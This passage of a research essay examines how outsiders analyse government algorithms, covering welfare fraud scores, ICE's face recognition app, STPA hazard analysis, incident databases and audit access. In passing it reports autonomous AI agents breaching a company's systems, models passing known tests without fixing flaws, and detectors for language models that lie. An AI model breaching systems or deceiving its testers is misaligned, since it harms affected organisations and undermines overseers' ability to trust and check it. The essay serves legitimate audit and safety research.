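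Rotterdam's manual left out information that the city's model used, so an analyst relying on it could have missed some of the inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire could have caused the opposite mistake because it included information that the score apparently didn't use. An analyst who finds a form should therefore label its fields as possible inputs until a technical document confirms them.

Outsiders were right about an effect of fraud checks at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, before they had the data. DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home really did so. In 2023 journalists reported, largely from the experience of lawyers, that the students it accused of fraud were overwhelmingly people with a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are an unusual sample, so this was weak evidence about DUO's checks as a whole. The non-profit Algorithm Audit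 later studied statistics on the students DUO had selected and found that those with a non-European migration background were overrepresented. DUO's risk profile used students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, but not their origins, so a researcher who saw only the inputs might have missed the problem.

### An American face recognition app

In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported from leaked emails that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a new app, Mobile Fortify, that let officers point a phone at someone to identify them by face or fingerprints. The face recognition relied on a system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) normally used for people entering or leaving the country.

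The main points of the press account were confirmed in January 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, listed the app in its public AI inventory. The ICE entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, confirms the app's purpose and its dependence on CBP's systems, and gives 20 May 2025 as the date it went into use. Reporters had described the app about five weeks after its launch, while it took eight months to appear in the official inventory. An internal privacy analysis listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) dates from February 2025, so the government had relevant records before the launch.

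The inventory also added details that matter to a safety analysis. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the inventory named the technology's supplier for the first time. The contract is between NEC and CBP, and ICE writes that it did not train, test or evaluate the models. An ICE officer who gets a wrong match is therefore using a model that CBP operates and NEC supplies. Anyone drawing the control structure would want to know how a report of that wrong match reaches NEC.

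In January, ICE listed its testing, impact assessment, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as still in progress, although officers had been using the app since the previous May. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) notes that agencies had until April to complete such safeguards or stop using the tool. ICE's listing is unusually good evidence of a safety problem because it comes from the agency itself.

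The size of the image database is less certain. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* took its figure from user manuals. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) later used federal records and gave a figure six times as high. The database may have grown, or the manuals' figure may have covered only the images the app searched at the time. The ICE entry gives no figure that would show which explanation is right.

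Some published conclusions about the app also go beyond the inventory. Biometric Update argues that several entries together describe one connected system. This has some support, since ICE describes sending images to CBP. The article also suggests that DHS may use scans from the field to adjust its models. That is reasonable to ask DHS about, but the inventory doesn't establish it.

DHS then posted a revised inventory in July 2026, which filled in many missing safeguards but also removed information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE reclassified a licence plate tool as a pilot and deleted its safeguard fields. ICE also gave a start date of June 2025 for a translation tool that the January version had listed as not yet deployed. A researcher who used the January inventory to check a press report about the translation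 tool would have wrongly concluded that the report was premature.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in the updated entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE describes its monitoring as sufficient but gives no results or performance rate. Outsiders still don't know how often the app misidentifies people.

### Which parts do outsiders get right?

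The table compares the three cases with the most detailed disclosures.

| Layer | Rotterdam | France | US app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public before the disclosure | Public before the disclosure | Press report confirmed |
| Purpose | Fraud detection, but the data mixed fraud with honest mistakes | Often called fraud detection, but the model looked for overpayments | Press report confirmed |
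| Inputs | Auditors identified language; the manual omitted caseworkers' notes | Critics identified poverty; the effect of emails came from the code | Faces and fingerprints confirmed |
| Weights | Needed the model | Needed the code | Still unknown |
| Threshold | Top tenth, though far fewer people investigated | Estimated at 0.6 | Still unknown |
| Effects | Groups flagged more often, but no error rates by group | Same | Still unknown |

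Outsiders were most accurate about whether a system existed and what broad types of input it used. They were usually right about its purpose too, but the label "fraud detection" can mislead. CNAF trained its model to find overpayments of at least €600 that had lasted at least six months, whether or not anyone had cheated. According to CNAF's 2026 document, only 7% of the checks triggered by the model led to a finding of fraud. An analyst who assumes the model targets fraud may count the other 93% as errors, though many could be real overpayments.

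Outsiders mostly couldn't determine weights and thresholds without the code. They sometimes guessed the direction of an effect correctly, as with poverty in France, but they couldn't have guessed its size or its odd exceptions. Claims about who gets selected held up better than one might expect, because people can observe some of the results without seeing the model. Dubois observed them through official statistics, and the journalists who covered DUO relied on lawyers' experience. The French and Dutch disclosures did not settle whether those selections were correct.

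The least accurate statements in these cases came from officials, including Moti's denial of bias and CNAF's denial that it produced a risk score. This doesn't mean that critics are generally more accurate than agencies, because officials have to answer specific accusations in public, which makes their mistakes easier to find, and the critics in these cases had good reasons for their suspicions.

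### Disclosed systems are unusual

All of these comparisons involve systems about which some information eventually became public. Lighthouse chose Rotterdam because no other city it contacted would share its code. At first, CNAF released full code only for models it no longer used. Agencies may be more willing to disclose models they have abandoned, and reporters have more reason to publish an analysis if they find something wrong. The disclosed systems could therefore be worse than average, or they could be better if agencies with something serious to hide resist disclosure the longest.

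When agencies disclose details of only some systems, outsiders' overall accuracy remains uncertain. Suppose researchers describe the inputs of 40 secret systems, and agencies later disclose the inputs of four. Even if the researchers were right about all four, their overall accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

Outsiders' good record on whether systems exist is partly a result of how we find the cases. When an agency discloses a system, it confirms that the system exists. But if a journalist reports a system that doesn't exist, there will be no code to release, and a denial from the agency may look like more secrecy. Mistaken reports are therefore much less likely to end up in a comparison like the one above.

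### Ways to catch errors earlier

The simplest precaution is for two analysts to build the reconstruction separately and compare their versions before they discuss it. Suppose one finds 20 arrows for the control structure, the other finds 24, and 15 appear in both. Together they have found 29 different arrows, so the overlap is 52%. (Measured against the first analyst's list alone it would be 75%, so anyone who publishes such a figure needs to define it.)

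A method that ecologists use to count animals can turn these numbers into a rough estimate of how many arrows both analysts missed. The second analyst found 15 of the first analyst's 20 arrows, or 75%. If that analyst found 75% of all the arrows in the documents, there are about 32 in total, so three are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to miss arrows that appear only in obscure footnotes. Neither can find an arrow that no document mentions, such as the one from caseworkers' notes to the Rotterdam score.

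Some evidence suggests that combining analyses helps. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individual participants did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. Hulme and colleagues warn in their 2023 study that pooling can also collect everyone's false alarms. The analysts should therefore check each arrow that only one of them drew against the source, and keep it only if the source supports it.

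Giving the agency a right of reply can correct mistakes that a second analyst wouldn't notice. Rotterdam's answer about the unused bias test is an example, because both analysts would have seen the test in the code. It helps to send the draft diagram with narrow questions, such as "Does a successful appeal reach the people who maintain the model?" CNAF didn't answer a detailed list of questions from Lighthouse and Le Monde, but it provided a statement and an interview. A researcher should publish such replies and label them as the agency's claims, since an agency can be wrong about its own system. When the reporters asked what a "0" meant in Rotterdam's native-language variable, the city didn't know, although half the people in the data had that value.

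Researchers should also keep dated copies of official pages, because an agency can change the pages without explanation, as DHS did. They could also publish specific predictions about a secret system with a probability for each, such as 80% that the model uses income and 30% that it uses nationality. If the code becomes public years later, anyone can check how often their 80% claims were right.

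## What can such a case study support in a safety analysis?

If a researcher predicts that a secret model uses income, it may take years for the code to be released and confirm or refute the prediction. Until then, the researcher has to decide how strongly to word each finding. Published rules alone can support the claim that appeals may never reach the people who maintain the score, but showing that appeals never reach them usually requires someone inside the agency.

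### Six kinds of claim

The table sorts claims by the evidence they need, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim | What documents can supply | What else it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard is possible given the structure | Rules, powers and information flows that allow it | Nothing, though staff could say whether something already prevents it | A Spanish inspector may take selection as a sign of recovery |
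| A safeguard is undocumented | A recorded search that finds no mention | Nothing | The Spanish sources don't mention successful appeals reaching the IT department |
| A safeguard is absent | An admission, or a finding by an auditor, court or inquiry | Internal records and the staff who would know | Rotterdam's director of income said the city never ran the bias test in its code |
| A hazard caused a particular harm | A judgment or inquiry that traces the decision | The person's file, the score and version used, the decision-maker's account | PwC couldn't establish which payment plans people lost because of the "1x1" tick |
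| Harm occurs at a certain rate | Published outcomes with a known total | Outcomes for a random sample, including people the system didn't flag | About 65% of the households the French model flagged had nothing to repay |
| The finding holds for other systems | A shared supplier, law or design | Comparable data on systems chosen without regard to scandal | Many American states bought their prescription score from the same company |

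An undocumented safeguard is easily mistaken for an absent one, but a failed search is weak evidence of absence when agencies publish so little. The difference hardly matters for some safeguards, such as an appeal route, which protects almost nobody if the agency has published nothing about it, because claimants don't know they can use it. It does matter for an internal bias test, which can work without being made public.

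Claims about causes are hard to support even after an official investigation. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson revisits the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The accident report doesn't explain why the plant's automated controls gave operators so little help during a restart. Leveson writes that some of the reasons for the poor safety management can only be surmised, because investigators hadn't asked the designers and managers about their decisions. A desk researcher who works from such a report has the same gaps and can't question the designers to fill them.

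We can measure a rate without knowing the cause of any single case. Suppose debt collectors refused a payment plan to 25% of people with the "1x1" tick and to 10% of otherwise similar people without it. The tick would then account for at least 15 of every 25 refusals among people who had it, but nobody could say which 15. That would be enough for a minister to decide whether to abolish the tick, though a lawyer for one of the 25 would still need that person's file.

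### Can an analysis do without probabilities?

STPA looks for ways harm could happen, so its users often say that it needs no estimate of how likely the harm is. This defence is convenient for outsiders, who rarely have the figures. Leveson goes further in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, arguing that nobody can predict the likelihood of an accident with any accuracy, because systems and the ways people use them keep changing.

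Leveson criticizes the risk matrix, a grid that ranks dangers by severity and likelihood. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, while an STPA found realistic ways for it to happen. In another case, a new naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment, and its operators ignored the STPA. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, which sounded to Leveson like one of the scenarios in the STPA. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she picked the examples herself. One collision also can't show that a low probability estimate was wrong.

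The defence works well when a fix is easy to make. DWP doesn't need to know how many employees would defer to a risk rating before it decides to hide the rating from them. But most agencies can't fix everything, and without likelihoods, a list of scenarios is unranked and has no clear stopping point.

A table of unsafe control actions has a fixed number of boxes, but each box can hold any number of contexts, and each context can have any number of causes. Leveson concedes that no non-mathematical process can ensure that an analysis is complete. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, produced so many results that the researchers added steps to prioritise them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) ranks unsafe control actions for the same kind of aircraft, partly using experts' opinions,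 and acknowledges that no scientifically definitive method exists.

Older methods have the same problem. Leveson's 2026 article describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard technique for finding deviations from normal operation. The team listed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) responds to the complaint about endless lists by noting that analysts can pick the loss that worries them most and pursue only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. This shortens the list, but whoever picks the loss also decides what is left out, and the remaining scenarios are still unranked.

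Leveson suggests ranking scenarios by the strength of the available controls instead of by likelihood. The table applies her four levels to the scenario in which the Spanish inspector takes selection as a sign of recovery.

| Level | Kind of control | What it could mean in the Spanish case |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Design eliminates the cause | Inspectors never learn which cases the program selected |
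| 2 | Design makes the cause rarer | The program mixes in randomly chosen cases, and inspectors know it does |
| 3 | Someone detects the problem and limits the damage | The institute tracks relapses after a discharge and reopens those cases |
| 4 | Only training and procedures | A manual tells inspectors to ignore the selection |

An outsider can often, but not always, place a documented safeguard on this scale. For example, UDK's rule that a caseworker reviews every flag belongs on level 3 if caseworkers can recognise a wrong flag, and on level 4 if they are only instructed to look.

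The scale can also put scenarios in the wrong order. Suppose training is the only control against one scenario, which arises once in 100,000 cases. Another arises once in 100 cases, and a check catches 90% of them. The second harms 100 people per 100,000 cases and the first at most one, yet the scale ranks the first as more urgent. Leveson admits she is assuming that stronger controls make harm less likely, but she considers this better than inventing probabilities. For an outsider with no data, it probably is.

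A desk researcher doesn't need probabilities to recommend that an agency close a gap. But claiming that the model does more harm than random checks, or that one gap should be funded before another, requires at least a rough rate for each side of the comparison. The researcher should also decide before starting where the analysis will stop, for instance after examining every control action for two chosen losses. Otherwise it will stop when money or patience runs out, and readers won't know what the researcher would have examined next.

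### Which systems become cases?

Any general claim about government algorithms depends on how the known ones came to light. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, 24 of which had led an organisation to abandon its system. When cases were similar, they chose those with enough public information to build a timeline. Their initial set had so many American and European cases that they searched separately for others, but only 16 of the final 40 involved countries outside the United States.

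Someone had to notice each of these systems before it could be studied. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, a change they were almost certain to notice. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. People may not complain if a program fails to offer them help they never knew about. Welfare and policing dominate the literature partly because a stopped payment or an arrest is visible, and partly because courts and open-records laws reach government agencies.

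Public cases can make serious harm look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 government systems do serious harm. If a harmful system has a 20% chance of becoming a public case and a harmless one has a 1% chance, researchers would expect to hear of 20 harmful systems and nine harmless ones. About 69% of the known systems would be harmful, compared with 10% of all systems.

Random selection would remove this bias, but researchers could still learn little from a handful of cases about how common a problem is. If they picked five systems at random and found that all five lacked a working appeal route, the true share of such systems could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Selection bias matters much less for a claim that something is possible, because one good case is enough to support it.

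Johnson and colleagues also warn that public sources may not give the real reason an organisation dropped its algorithm. A city can cite fairness when the actual problem was money. The abandonment of a system therefore doesn't prove that its critics were right about what was wrong with it.

### What incident databases can add

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm involving AI, which could help analysts look beyond single cases. Most of its material comes from the media, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts this with aviation, which has its own investigators. Critics say news reports contain too little detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake.

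Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to work out technical causes from these reports anyway. They labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, with the system's goal, its methods and the likely technical causes of failure. Analysts mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they are less certain but have more than a guess. They also attach the passage that supports the label and explain their reasoning. About 51% of the labels were "potential".

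Recording the passage and the confidence together is a good model for provenance labels. However, when a report gives no cause, analysts infer one from earlier incidents with the same goal and from what experts know about such systems, and this inference is fragile. If earlier analysts blamed biased data for several face recognition failures, the next analyst may blame it too, and the database will then appear to contain more evidence for that cause. The labels also cover only technical failures, so none fits an appeals office that never contacts the developers.

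*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared three incident databases and found that they recorded sectors and locations better than causes or responses. The databases also didn't link incidents to registers of systems in use. Turri was still proposing that link in 2026, in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, at a workshop of the American standards agency NIST. With such a link, readers of DWP's register entry could see whether a tribunal had criticised the model, and readers of the tribunal case could find out which version was in use.

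These databases can't support the calculation of an incident rate. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the field hasn't agreed on whether near misses count, or whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal could be counted as one incident or more than 26,000. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable in such records.

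Mandatory reporting could improve the evidence. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes how voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The EU AI Act will require reports of serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a discriminatory benefit score. California's law covers only critical incidents with the most advanced models, so it excludes an ordinary welfare score. Under both laws, the reports go to public authorities, and outside researchers may have to file records requests to see them.

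Governments could also start collecting data on AI failures without a law. In its slides for NIST, the AI Incident Database observes that governments use AI so extensively that they have their own interest in doing so. It also notes that safety data can become evidence in a liability claim, which makes the subject politically difficult.

### How much access does an audit need?

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that there are far too many possible inputs for black-box testing to cover, and that a developer who knows the test can make the model pass without fixing its underlying flaws. They want auditors to have white-box access (to a model's weights and internal calculations) and "outside-the-box" access (to documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test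 results).

An outsider who obtains an impact assessment through FOI has a small part of this last category, outside-the-box access, even if they can't query the model. According to Casper and colleagues, auditors need this kind of information to evaluate a developer's methods, and even full access to the model doesn't replace it. Documents are therefore useful even when testing is possible, although the agency usually decides which ones an outsider sees.

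Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for an audit. An auditor who queries a system knows that the answer came from it, at least if the developer is honest, and the same test works on systems with quite different designs. Cen and Alur agree that such tests can't reveal developers' intentions or whether the developers followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than their positions suggest, because Cen and Alur discuss the minimum an auditor needs, while the other paper discusses what a rigorous audit requires.

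In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained auditing models with different amounts of access, data and computing power and measured how well each performed. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing model, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internals typically reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

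In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting this, however many queries it sent, but seeing the internals helped substantially.

The fairness result suggests that outsiders may learn more about whom a score flags from a good table of outcomes by group than from the score's source code. The manipulation result suggests that outsiders might never notice if an agency published a false table. Both results are only suggestive for government systems, because Goyal and colleagues used small artificial classifiers with five inputs. They mention documentation as something future experiments could vary, but they didn't test it.

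Investigations after an incident depend on access too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can check the training data for tampering, and the firm using the assistant can replay its logs. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can be much less confident about the cause. A desk researcher typically has even less access than that regulator. Some evidence also disappears quickly, so later access may not help if nobody kept the logs.

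Researchers often can't get better access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three investigators had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Government agencies can be just as restrictive. UDK, for example, refused a joint audit.

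For many systems, then, an outside study is the only realistic independent check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users and external researchers may see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Outside work can also have quick effects. Johnson and colleagues report that Oregon decided to stop using a child welfare model two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, although the project had been running for four years.

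Desk research can show that a hazard is possible far more easily than it can rule one out. A study that found no problems therefore can't prove that an agency's system is safe, though the agency could cite it as proof.

The usefulness of an outside study depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Critics usually can't get the data they need to rebut a presumption that a system is fair. But if the agency has to show that its safeguards work, a researcher can challenge it by reporting that they found no documentation of them.

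### Do benefit scores say anything about advanced AI?

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe's response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that the field mistakes a model's reliability for safety. In his view, people can design safety only into a whole system, not into a model alone, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The government cases give this view some support, since the "1x1" tick harmed people without predicting anything and Robodebt harmed people using only an average.

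The interim version of the report Dobbe criticises, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered only technical ways of reducing risk, but it called political, legal and social ones "equally important" and described the two as highly intertwined. Dobbe could fairly reply that if they are so intertwined, it makes little sense to study one without the other.

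A sceptic could object that simple systems reveal little about advanced ones. The French benefits model added up weights, and Avola applies written rules. Neither can plan, use tools or deceive its testers. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to catch large language models lying. With the most data and access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but they averaged 0.67 on new kinds. The history of benefit scores would not help anyone improve that figure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank systems by how hard they are to investigate, from classical machine learning up to groups of AI agents, whose messages and actions create kinds of evidence that simpler models lack.

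The objection is convincing for model behaviour but weaker for the organisations around a model. If an agency replaced its score with a language model, the same caseworkers would read the output and the same appeals office would handle complaints. In her 2026 article, Leveson argues that the events in an accident are usually unique, but systemic causes such as poor feedback and complacency recur across an industry. Turri and Dzombak observe that AI failures are usually specific to one system and its context. Both can be right, since many cities may habitually fail to count errors even if only one uses a particular faulty input variable.

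However, systemic causes generalise well partly because they are vague. Almost any organisation has "inadequate feedback" somewhere, so finding it again proves little. A case study is more useful if it leads to a prediction that could be wrong. The Dutch city that uses Avola kept no error figures because it considered errors marginal. A researcher could predict that agencies using language models to advise caseworkers don't count wrong advice either, then ask twenty of them.

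Analysts have already applied the method to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies it to the most capable models, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study the danger that people lose control of such systems. But being able to draw a control structure for an advanced model doesn't mean that findings about a Dutch benefits office apply to it.

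### A reporting standard

Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it. Readers of a desk study need the equivalent information about its documents. A published study should include:

- Search log: every register, website and archive the researcher searched, with the search terms and dates, including searches that found nothing.
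- Cut-off date: the last day on which the researcher looked for evidence. Dates of events should carry a mark for known, estimated or unknown, an option that Sidhu and colleagues discuss for incident reports.
- Version: the model version each claim concerns, or the period if the version is secret.
- Provenance labels: one for every element, with the supporting passage.
- Rival explanations: the best alternative to each main claim, and the evidence that would tell them apart.
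- Agency response: the questions the researcher sent, the full reply or the lack of one, and any changes the researcher made as a result.
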